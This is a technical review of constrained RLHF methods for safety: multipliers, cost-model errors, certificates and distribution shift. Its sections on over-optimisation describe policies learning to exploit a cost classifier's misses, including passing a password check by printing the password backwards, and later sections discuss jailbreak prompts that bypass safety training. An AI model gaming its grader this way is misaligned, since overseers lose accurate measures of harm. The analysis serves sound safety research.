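If all four responses violate the limit equally, subtracting the group mean leaves each with a cost of zero, so the cost contributes no gradient, however large λ is. This example is also illustrative, but the situation can easily arise on the most dangerous prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 99 per cent of the time, all eight responses in a group will be harmful 92 per cent of the time. These violations still raise the measured average cost, so λ grows and changes the model's behaviour on other prompts. A graded cost avoids the problem unless all the responses get the same score.

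### Standardising each score first

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* fixes this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them using the multipliers. It normalises the multipliers so that the weights on the reward and all the constraints add up to 1. One constraint can still dominate when necessary, and raising its weight lowers the others. In the group of four, raising the cost-to-reward weight ratio from 1 to 10 shrinks the gap between the helpful and unhelpful safe responses from 1 to 0.18. But this drop follows directly from the chosen weights, and it applies equally to groups with no violations.

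The paper notes that this does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, in which λ is the exchange rate between reward and cost and is the same for every prompt. Combining the scores before standardising keeps that exchange rate within each group, but prevents λ from changing how strongly one group counts relative to another. Standardising first lets the multipliers control the strength of each signal, but changes the exchange rate to λσ_R/σ_C, where λ is now the ratio of the cost weight to the reward weight.

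For an indicator cost, σ_C is about 0.12 on a prompt where one response in 64 is harmful and 0.5 on a prompt where half are. If the rewards vary equally on both prompts, the same multipliers penalise a harmful response about four times as heavily on the first prompt as on the second. The average cost can still reach its limit, because the multipliers keep adjusting until it does, but the resulting policy may not be the most helpful one within that limit.

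The researchers first compared the two approaches in a 10-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged. The lava and battery violation rates each had a limit of 1 per cent. Across five runs, standardising the scores first gave more stable learning and let the violation rates rise towards their limits. Combining the scores first drove both rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. When the researchers fixed the weights by hand, a lava weight of just 0.01 was enough to produce this effect. This is probably because few episodes reach the goal early in training, so in many groups only the costs vary, and standardising the combined score gives them full strength despite their small weights.

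They then trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to drive in NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark of recorded and synthetic traffic scenes. The constrained methods had a target of 99 per cent compliance with each of three rules: avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction. The overall score in the table ranges from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the model breaks any of these rules or runs a red light.

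| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, hand-tuned weights, standardised first | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
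| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The compliance rates are for real scenes. Standardising first gave the best score on those scenes, but all three rates missed the 99 per cent target on the test scenes. PPO-Lagrangian had fewer collisions and a higher score on the synthetic scenes, where the model had to recover from unusual positions and which the researchers treat as outside the training distribution.

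With the combined score, the weight on the drivable-area rule rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main driving objective approached zero. Compliance still didn't reach its target, while progress along the route kept increasing for much of the run. This fits the arithmetic above, because the driving objective returns to full strength in any group where all trajectories comply or all break the rule. With separate standardisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. At around 2,500 steps, collisions had become more frequent, so the collision multiplier rose sharply and training shifted its emphasis from one rule to another.

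The third test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, while correctness, correct formatting and giving a whole number as the answer were constraints. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4 | 64.2 | 89.1 |
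| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0 | 75.1 | 73.1 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 71.2 | 80.2 | 88.7 |

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined score averaged 120 tokens per answer, compared with 257 under separate standardisation. Its answers were shorter but less accurate, a trade-off the constraint was meant to prevent. Neither constrained GRPO nor PPO-Lagrangian was better in every test, so removing the value model does not by itself make a constraint ineffective. These experiments covered driving and mathematics, so they don't establish how the methods compare on harmful requests.

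Standardisation can also exaggerate trivial differences. Three responses that score 1 and one that scores 0.99 produce the same advantages as three that score 1 and one that scores 0. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) avoids this by giving the denominator a minimum value that grows with the size of the scores. It also subtracts a penalty for violations after the normalisation, so that the denominator cannot shrink the penalty.

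Rownak and colleagues test their method on a simulated hybrid vehicle whose battery must end a trip of 3,605 time steps near a target charge. They prove that if the added penalty is large enough and the batch contains both successes and failures, successful trips have a higher average advantage than failed ones. With their method, an average of 75.4 per cent of trips met the target on a sustained basis, compared with 27.4 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. When every trip fails equally, all receive the same added penalty, so it gives no information about which actions would have led to success.

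### Is a fixed penalty simpler?

A developer could avoid the dynamics of λ by never updating it. An ordinary fixed weight has to be almost exactly λ* to bring the average cost to the limit and no further. As described earlier, CS-RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, penalises only the excess over the limit, which makes the choice less delicate:

maximise J(π) − λ v(π), where v(π) = max( 0, C(π) − d ).

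Their theorem follows from comparing two policies. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises this objective and π* the best policy within the limit. Since π* has no violation, its objective value is simply J(π*), and π̂ must do at least as well:

J(π̂) − λ v(π̂) ≥ J(π*).

It follows that π̂ earns at least as much reward as π*, and that its violation is at most ( J(π̂) − J(π*) ) / λ. As with the rectified costs earlier, this bound is at most R_max/λ if all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and at most 2R_max/λ if they can be as low as −R_max. The theorem allows negative rewards but requires only λ ≥ R_max/ε to keep the violation at or below ε.

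A small example shows that this λ is not enough. Suppose the limit is 0, R_max is 1 and ε is 0.1, so λ is 10. Response A has reward 1 and cost 0.15, and response B has reward −1 and cost 0. Always giving A has an objective value of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and always giving B has a value of −1. Any mixture of the two has a value in between, so the best policy always gives A and exceeds the limit by 0.15, which is more than ε.

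With strong duality, a much smaller penalty can be enough, because no policy's reward can exceed J(π*) by more than λ* times its violation. Combining this with the inequality above gives (λ − λ*) v(π̂) ≤ 0, so any λ above λ* leads to no violation. In the last example λ* is about 13.3, so a penalty of 14 would make "always B" the best policy. This penalty switches off once the model meets the limit, whereas an ordinary fixed weight above λ* would keep pushing the cost down.

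These results require π̂ to be a global optimum, which PPO doesn't guarantee for a neural network. The published bound can also require an impractically large penalty. If rewards range from −10 to 10, keeping the violation below 0.01 takes a λ of 2,000. Pandit and colleagues say they use a moderate λ in practice and no information about R_max. With a λ of 10, the corrected bound in this example would be 2, which guarantees nothing because their cost model never gives a score above 1. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty they add during training, which loosens the bound further.

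Although λ is fixed, the weight on the cost is λ when the measured average cost is above the limit and 0 when it is below, so near the limit the weight can jump between the two from batch to batch. CS-RLHF avoids the delay of a slowly growing multiplier, but it relies on the same noisy measurement, and a larger λ makes each jump larger.

For harmlessness, human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF on 677 of 1,172 prompts and Safe RLHF on 455. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but CS-RLHF also used a new cost model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. SACPO also uses a fixed weight. Judges preferred it to CS-RLHF for harmlessness 509 times and preferred CS-RLHF 554 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

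The driving experiment supports adaptive multipliers more strongly. The hand-tuned weights left the model slightly worse than before training, while the adaptive ones improved it considerably. But the researchers tried only two sets of fixed weights for each way of standardising the scores. As in the test of Safe RLHF, there was no control run with the weights fixed at the adaptive run's final values.

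An adaptive multiplier is most useful when a developer doesn't know the right weight, or when several constraints compete and their difficulty changes during training. Once the multiplier reaches a reasonable value, there is less reason to keep adjusting it. A developer could fix λ near its average over the later part of the run and continue training with a constant KL penalty, since the best policy for that λ is then unique. Another option is to save several checkpoints and choose among them by measured cost, as C-DPO does. The chosen checkpoint needs testing on fresh prompts, because the lowest measured cost may be partly due to chance.

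## What happens when the learned cost model is wrong?

The theorems about constrained training assume a known cost, but a language model's cost comes from a network fitted to human labels. A proof that training meets the limit therefore applies only to that network's scores. The guarantees in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, for example, concern learned reward signals. Experiments often rely on learned scores too. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), the researchers maximised safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness, and the shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.24 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data. Learned models produced all of these scores, so they don't show how people would judge the responses.

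### How accurate is a cost model?

Dai and colleagues tested a cost model for each of their three rounds of training. They also tested a unified cost model, which they trained on a balanced sample from all three rounds and used only for evaluation.

| Cost model | Ranks the more harmful response correctly | Classifies safe and unsafe correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Second round | 76.07% | 84.54% |
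| Third round | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The unified model ranked 70.44 per cent of the pairs correctly, which is modest because guessing would get half of them right. Classification became less accurate after the first round. By then the responses came from models that had already trained against an earlier cost model, and some of the prompts came from successful attacks. Either change could have made the responses harder to judge.

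The human labels are noisy too. As mentioned earlier, annotators agreed on safety 66.53 per cent of the time, which limits how well any model can predict their labels. If a share p of annotators would call a response unsafe, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible guess matches one annotator's label with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Agreement of 66.53 per cent therefore caps accuracy at about 79 per cent. The unified model's accuracy of 85.83 per cent is above that cap, so the two figures cannot come from the same raw labels. The agreement figure may refer to rankings, or quality checks may have removed some of the disagreement from the test set.

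A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error that affect training differently. If the cost model misses a harmful response, training does not penalize it, but if the cost model flags a harmless one, the language model learns to avoid it.

### The flagged rate and the true rate

Suppose a developer limits the share of responses that the cost model flags to 10 per cent, and the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe responses. Let h be the true rate of harmful responses and s the share of them that the cost model catches. Then

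flagged rate = s·h + 0.05·(1 − h), so h = (flagged rate − 0.05) / (s − 0.05).

If the cost model flags 80 per cent of harmful responses and 5 per cent of harmless ones, a flagged rate of 10 per cent means that 6.7 per cent of all responses are harmful. If training lowers the share of harmful responses it flags to 40 per cent, the same flagged rate means that 14.3 per cent are harmful. The multiplier λ doesn't adjust for the increase because the flagged rate is still 10 per cent.

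Training can lower the catch rate this far without producing any new kind of harmful response. The closed-form policy described earlier multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp((R − λC)/β). Let C be 1 for a flagged response and 0 otherwise, and consider harmful responses to one prompt that all have the same reward. Training then raises the probability of the missed responses relative to the flagged ones by a factor of exp(λ/β). If the cost model flagged 80 per cent of them at first, a λ of 1.8β, which is only 0.18 when β = 0.1, cuts the relative weight of each flagged response to a sixth and lowers the catch rate to 40 per cent.

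The same reweighting reduces false alarms, from 5 to about 0.9 per cent of safe responses. This makes a constant flagged rate even more misleading. If 10 per cent of responses are still flagged, 23 per cent are actually unsafe, because fewer of the flags are false alarms.

A cost model's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't reveal the errors it makes during training, because the test responses don't change as the policy does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) makes the same point about reward models, which have to score new samples throughout training, some unlike anything in their training data. It adds that the KL penalty alone has not been enough to stop the policy from exploiting the resulting errors.

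Reviewers can detect the problem by reading responses that the cost model did not flag. In the first example, they would find one or two harmful responses in every 100 unflagged ones if the model flags 80 per cent of harmful responses, and nine or ten if it flags 40 per cent. Even a small sample would show the difference, if the responses come from the current policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends using held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts rather than relying on a high reward-model score.

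### Over-optimisation of the reward

Researchers studied this problem for rewards before they studied it for costs. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, training a policy against a smaller model almost always raises that model's score, but the gold score often rises at first and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models and more data reduced this over-optimisation.

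*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes overoptimization to uncertainty about the reward and to the shift in the policy's responses. It proposes finding the best policy for an adversarially chosen reward model, so that the policy gains less from scores the data don't support. A cost model could similarly assign higher costs to responses whose costs are uncertain.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to stop raising each reward once it no longer tracks quality. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the reply matched the wording of a human one. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as informing or asking a question. To avoid paying for human ratings, the researchers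 measured true quality with an average of other automatic text metrics.

Training on either reward alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. A reward's proxy point is its value where quality peaked. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the proxy points found by training on each reward separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained the model to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while bringing each reward exactly to its proxy point. Because this is an equality constraint, the multiplier can become negative, so training lowers a reward that has risen past its proxy point. This method scored slightly higher than one that only required each reward to reach its proxy point, and both beat ordinary PPO with the best fixed weights from ten runs. Setting the thresholds 10 per cent above or below the proxy points made the results worse.

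The method needs some access to the true measure of quality to find the proxy points, as its designers acknowledge. The multipliers can also be hard to tune. *L3Ms* (2024) compared its method with this approach on learned helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and found the multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate.

An ordinary cost limit already partly protects against over-optimising the cost, because the multiplier λ falls once the average cost is below the limit. But the reward still favours harmful responses that the cost model misses, and setting a proxy point for the average cost would not remove that incentive.

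### The CS-RLHF critique

Pandit and colleagues, whose CS-RLHF method uses a fixed penalty, also object to how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. Ranking k responses to a prompt produces k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. A comparison between two safe responses pushes up the cost of the less safe one, and they argue that enough of these comparisons can push that cost above zero.

In their example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and a second safe response always ranks as more harmful. With k = 5, there are two comparisons for every label, and the best cost for the second response is about 0.1, so the cost model treats it as unsafe.

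However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published avoids this imbalance by including one label term for each response in every comparison. With that correction, the second response in the example gets a cost of −0.45, which is safe. The example also depends on fixing the first cost at −0.9. If both costs can change, values of −10 and −5 fit the ranking and both labels almost perfectly, however many comparisons there are. A real network may still make the error, but the comparisons don't make it inevitable.

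Their second objection is that the cost model reacts to keywords. Besides the lock-picking reply, they describe a user who wants sensitive information from government databases. The assistant refuses and calls social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access) "dangerous and unethical". Safe RLHF's cost model marked this refusal as unsafe.

XSTest is a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted the Safe RLHF policy's answers to only 18 of the harmless prompts, while human reviewers accepted the answers to 221.

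On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8 per cent, far below the 85.83 per cent reported in the original paper. Sensitivity to keywords could contribute to this pattern. Scores that are all too high could also contribute, because they would put most safe responses above zero, the threshold for flagging a response as unsafe.

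### A classifier as the cost model

Pandit and colleagues replaced the rankings with a plain classifier. They fine-tuned the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, so that it estimates the probability that a response is harmful. Any content that could assist malicious use counts as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. When they trained the classifier on the Safe RLHF data instead, it classified 97 per cent of the same 1,000 examples correctly, with 22 false alarms and 8 misses.

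On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF's own cost model classified 106 of the CS-RLHF policy's responses as safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF policy's. But only the CS-RLHF policy had trained against that cost model.

The researchers built a collection of 3,680 examples and drew both the training data and the test set from it. A human expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of these examples, including safe responses that contain sensitive keywords. The test therefore favours a classifier trained on the same definition of harm and the same kinds of example.

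A smaller experiment with human judges separates the effect of the new cost model from that of the fixed penalty:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty on the excess | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty on the excess | 93.6% | 90.3% |

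The new cost model helped more than the fixed penalty did, and using both raised the share of safe responses by more than the sum of their separate gains. The researchers again drew the prompts from their own collection. The result contrasts with Dai and colleagues' earlier finding that a plain classifier makes a worse cost model. The two teams used different data and base models, so it is unclear how much the rankings help.

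### Did the policy exploit the new classifier?

In a human check of 1,000 responses from the CS-RLHF policy, reviewers judged 56 of the 898 responses that the classifier had passed to be harmful. The reported verdicts don't cover the 102 responses it flagged, so the harm rate across all 1,000 is between 5.6 and 15.8 per cent. Even if all 102 were harmful, the classifier would have caught only 65 per cent of the harmful responses, while the version trained on Safe RLHF data caught 98.5 per cent on its fixed test set.

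Over-optimisation could explain part of this gap, but the prompts and the training data also differed. The classifier also made errors on responses from Safe RLHF's policy, which had never been trained against it. It passed 786 of those responses as safe, but 72 of the 786 were harmful, so it caught at most 75 per cent of the harmful responses.

XSTest gives a second comparison. Its score gives a 70 per cent weight to the share of acceptable answers to harmless prompts and a 30 per cent weight to the share of acceptable answers to harmful ones. Safe RLHF's policy scored 0.911 when the classifier judged its answers and 0.887 when people did. The policy trained against the classifier scored 0.964 and 0.917. The classifier's verdicts gave both policies higher scores than human verdicts did, and the gap was about twice as large for the policy trained against it.

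The classifier became more lenient relative to people only on the harmless prompts, where it accepted 16 more answers than they did, up from 4. On the harmful prompts, the difference shrank from 8 answers to 2. Over-optimising against the classifier would produce such an increase in leniency, so the comparison suggests that the policy learned to satisfy the classifier better than it satisfied people, but not that more harmful answers got through.

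### Costs checked by a program

For some harms, a developer can replace the learned cost model with a program that checks whether a response contains a known password, generated code deletes a protected file, or a simulated car leaves the road. The result doesn't depend on annotators, and the program doesn't make the kind of errors a neural network might make on unusual responses.

But someone has to define the harm in terms a program can test. Of the 14 categories in the Safe RLHF data, privacy violations can partly be defined this way, because a developer may have a list of the private information. Hate speech and encouragement of self-harm depend much more on meaning and context. A list of forbidden words would flag a novel or a medical explanation and miss a threat in polite language.

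An exact calculation can also be a poor measure of what the developer wants. METEOR, a fixed formula for comparing texts, stopped tracking quality in the experiment by Moskovitz and colleagues when training pushed its value too high. Similarly, a policy trained not to print a password could get past an exact-match check by printing it backwards.

### Costs learned from demonstrations

When a harm is easier to illustrate than to define, a developer can learn the cost from examples of good and bad behaviour. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* proposes this for toxicity and factual errors, but tests it only on navigation. The agent has to cross a five-by-five grid without entering a danger zone, and receives its position in words, such as "You are in room (2, 3)". Despite the title, the learned constraint in the basic version is a table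 of estimated violation probabilities for each action in each room, rather than a sentence.

The training method labels every step of a safe route as safe and every step of an unsafe route as a violation, so it can mislabel harmless steps. If an agent walks safely through three rooms and then enters the danger zone, the method labels all four moves as violations. A harmless move that appears equally often in safe and unsafe routes would get a cost of about 0.5. The learned table did show somewhat raised costs for some harmless moves.

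The researchers also used DistilBERT, a small language model, as the agent. After they had added a second danger zone, the results over ten trials were:

| Constraint | Reached the goal safely | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 2.18 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 20% | 0 |
| Written by hand | 90% | 0.04 |

The learned constraint prevented all violations, but the agent rarely reached the goal. This could happen if the constraint also penalized safe actions. The hand-written constraint, which a program could check exactly, allowed a few violations, but the agent was far more useful.

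The learned constraint also needed new demonstrations when the danger zones changed. For a chatbot, someone would similarly have to collect examples of each new kind of harm, and the resulting cost would still be a learned model that training could exploit.

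## Does the guarantee hold for prompts outside the training data?

Even with a perfect cost model, a language model that appears to meet the constraint E[C(x,y)] ≤ d can exceed the limit in use. The constraint averages over prompts from some distribution D, and the developer may have tested too few prompts to know the true average. Real users may also send a different mix of prompts, or someone may search for prompts that produce harmful responses. A statistical test accounts well for a small sample, and robust training helps with some changes in the mix, but neither offers much protection against a determined attacker.

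### Testing the finished model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces HC-RLHF, a variant of Safe RLHF that tests the trained model before returning it. The method guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, a value the developer chooses.

The developer first splits the prompts into a training set and a test set of n prompts. Training uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

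average cost + K · standard deviation of the costs ≤ d, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n,

where B is the batch size and t comes from Student's t-distribution (about 1.3 for δ = 0.1). The researchers found by experiment that the factors 4 and 2 work well. The extra margin is there because training checks the constraint again and again on the same prompts, so a model can look safer on them than it is on new ones. With a batch of 128 and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, their average must be about 5 points below the limit.

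Penalising the standard deviation can count against making a very safe response safer, because doing so widens the spread of costs. With K = 0.5, this happens once the response's cost is more than two standard deviations below the average.

The trained model then answers the test prompts, and the developer computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

U = average cost + t · standard deviation / √n.

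If U is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. In the example above, U is only 0.2 points higher than the measured average, so the margin in training is about 25 times what the test requires. (The published algorithm compares U with 0 instead of d, which is correct only when d is 0.)

If U is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found". This outcome counts as safe under the theorem, which doesn't cover what the developer does next. The developer might go back to the base model, which could be more harmful than the rejected one. Retraining and testing again also weakens the guarantee. If ten unsafe candidates are each tested on fresh prompts and each has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65 per cent.

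The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, but measured the failure rate only on the smallest, with δ = 0.1, a limit of 0 and 1,000 training examples resampled for each trial. All 30 candidates passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would give a 95 per cent upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate, just under the 10 per cent that δ allows. But resampled trials are not fully independent, and because every candidate was safe, the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

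On Llama3.2-3B, the researchers compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. An automated judge preferred HC-RLHF for harmlessness on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF on 29, a difference that could be due to chance. HC-RLHF's larger training margin may explain these results. Training Safe RLHF with a limit a few points stricter would have provided a better control.

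### What the certificate covers

Passing the test certifies the cost model's average score on single-turn prompts from the same distribution as the test set, so any errors in the cost model carry over to the result.

A more basic problem is that HC-RLHF's cost scale has no fixed zero point. Its cost model learns only from comparisons between responses, without the safe/unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero, so an average cost below 0 has no definite meaning. A developer could solve this by restoring the labels, or by having people judge the test responses and counting the harmful ones.

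Counting harmful responses would require a different bound, however. The formula for U assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for rare events. If none of 3,000 responses is harmful, the average and standard deviation are both 0, so U is 0 and the test would certify a harm rate of zero. At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper offers as an alternative for bounded costs, gives an upper bound of 2.2 per cent, and the exact calculation gives 0.1 per cent.

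A limit on the average cost can also allow rare harms. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this limit with first-order stochastic dominance, which requires the trained model to exceed each cost level no more often than a reference model does. This constraint covers the most severe responses too, but it allows as many of them as the reference model produces.

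### What a harm rate of 0.1 per cent allows

As calculated earlier, 3,000 independent responses without a harmful one give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the harm rate. One harmful response among the 3,000 raises the bound to 0.16 per cent, and bringing it back to 0.1 per cent takes about 4,700 responses in total, with no further harmful ones.

A service that gives 100 million responses a day could produce up to 100,000 harmful ones a day and still satisfy the bound. To certify a rate of one in a million, which would still allow 100 harmful responses a day, the developer would need people or software to judge about 3 million responses and find none harmful.

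The rate also matters when a user repeats a request. If a request has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one harmful response is 9.5 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 3,000. The certificate doesn't limit the rate for any particular request. An average rate of 0.1 per cent could come from one prompt in 1,000 that always produces a harmful response, and a user who finds that prompt needs only one attempt.

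### When the mix of prompts changes

The theorem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* assumes a stationary prompt distribution, but the paper notes that harmful prompts may become more common or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. A change in the prompts can raise the harm rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of questions about weapons and to no other questions. If 2 per cent of the test prompts are about weapons, the overall harm rate is 0.1 per cent. If that share rises to 20 per cent after release, the harm rate becomes 1 per cent.

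A developer can still bound the harm by limiting how much the mix of prompts can change. If no kind of prompt becomes more than w times as common, the harm rate rises at most w-fold. In the weapons example, w is 10 and the harm rate rises by the full factor of 10. Conditional value at risk, described earlier, gives a similar bound. Applied to each prompt's average cost with α = 0.1, it equals the highest overall average cost possible when no prompt becomes more than ten times as common.

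Another way to measure the change is total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance is ρ, the harm rate can rise by at most ρ. This bound is much weaker for rare harms. Moving 1 per cent of the traffic could raise a certified rate of 0.1 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

### Training against a set of distributions

Robust training optimises for the worst case in a chosen set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, defines an uncertainty set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The best robust policy has the highest guaranteed return across that set. For a single-turn chatbot, the main uncertainty is in the prompts, so the set 𝒰 contains prompt distributions Q:

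maximise min over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[R] subject to max over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[C] ≤ d.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies this idea to the reward, without a cost constraint. Its set contains every distribution within total variation distance ρ of the training data. At each step, the algorithm finds the worst weights for the examples in a batch and uses them in the update. For example, when training the policy with ten prompts and ρ = 0.2, the algorithm moves all the weight from the two prompts with the best scores to the one with the worst, which then counts three times as much as before.

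They used the same method to train reward models based on Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses:

| Training | Reasoning | Safety | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.8% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Robust, ρ = 0.1 | 68.9% | 80.8% | 72.7% |
| Robust, ρ = 0.2 | 71.4% | 80.9% | 72.9% |
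| Robust, ρ = 0.4 | 52.1% | 71.2% | 61.0% |
| Robust, ρ = 1.0 | 44.7% | 48.2% | 46.4% |

A small uncertainty set improved reasoning but not safety. A large one ruined the reward model, probably because training then depended on the few hardest examples in each batch, some of which may be mislabelled. When Mandal and colleagues trained policies with PPO, setting ρ to 0.1 raised the score on one unfamiliar test set from 66.9 to 68.1 and on another from 59.9 to 61.6. Safety scores on RewardBench stayed between 38.5 and 41.2 for every ρ tested, compared with 40.0 for standard PPO.

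Reweighting only changes how much existing prompts count, so it can't prepare a model for a language or topic missing from the training data. The convergence theorem for the policy has the same limit, since it assumes that every prompt has at least some minimum probability in the training distribution.

### Does the multiplier still work under uncertainty?

Adding a cost constraint to a robust problem can break strong duality, as mentioned earlier for uncertain transition probabilities. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly (2025) points out a related difficulty. The worst case for the reward may differ from the worst case for the cost, so an algorithm can't combine the two into r − λc and look for a single worst case. Ganguly's method lowers the worst-case cost while any constraint is violated and otherwise raises the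 worst-case reward, without using a multiplier.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* also avoids the multiplier, though it notes that a positive duality gap doesn't prove that Lagrangian methods fail to converge. Its method satisfied the constraints in a grid world where a non-robust method could violate them in the worst case.

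The gap doesn't arise if only the prompts are uncertain, each response counts as one action and the policy can be any distribution over responses. For a fixed mix of prompts, the expected reward and cost are then linear in the response probabilities. The maximum of linear costs is convex and the minimum of linear rewards is concave, so the problem is convex. Strong duality holds if some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the limit for every mix in the set. A developer could therefore keep the multiplier and update it using each batch's average cost, with the prompts weighted to make that average as high as the set allows.

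*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* covers a different kind of uncertainty, namely errors in the function that scores the policy. Its uncertainty set contains possible parameters of that function, for example all reward functions within some distance of an estimate. The method could in principle represent a change in the prompts by reweighting their costs, but the paper's language model experiment doesn't do this.

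In that experiment, the uncertainty set is a range of multipliers from 0 to a maximum, so the "worst-case" parameter is the usual λ. The prompts come from the training data, and the reported result is that the objective stabilizes, which doesn't show that the model stays safe when something changes. The convergence theorem also assumes that the objective is strongly concave in the uncertain parameter, but the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the theorem doesn't directly cover this case.

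### Users who search for harmful responses

An attacker chooses prompts rather than sampling them from a distribution. To cover every possible attacker, the uncertainty set would have to include all prompt distributions, and the constraint would then limit the average cost on each prompt separately. Testing a finite sample of prompts can't certify that a model meets this limit without assumptions about how it behaves on untested prompts.

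*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) states that adversarial prompts still reliably bypass safety training because users can write prompts unlike those used in that training. Policies also differed greatly on such prompts in the CS-RLHF jailbreak tests described earlier. Adding successful attacks to the training set, as Dai and colleagues did, brings D closer to the attacks already found, but users can then look for others.

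Safety training can also make a model harder to attack in some categories of harm but easier in others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to obtain harmful outputs, and compares Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a model trained for safety with reinforcement learning, with its base model. The safety-trained model was much harder to attack on harassment, misinformation and general harm. But for cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities, an attacker got more harmful output per unit of computation from the safety-trained model than from the base model. The computation needed to attack the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between categories.

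The paper suggests that uneven training data are the likely cause, since some categories of harm get more than three times as much coverage as others. A limit on the overall average would allow the same imbalance. Separate limits for each category would help, but they need more testing. To certify a harm rate below 0.1 per cent in each of the 14 Safe RLHF categories, with 95 per cent confidence in all of them together, a developer would need about 5,600 responses per category, or 79,000 in total, with none of them harmful. The certificate would still cover only the kinds of prompt in the test.

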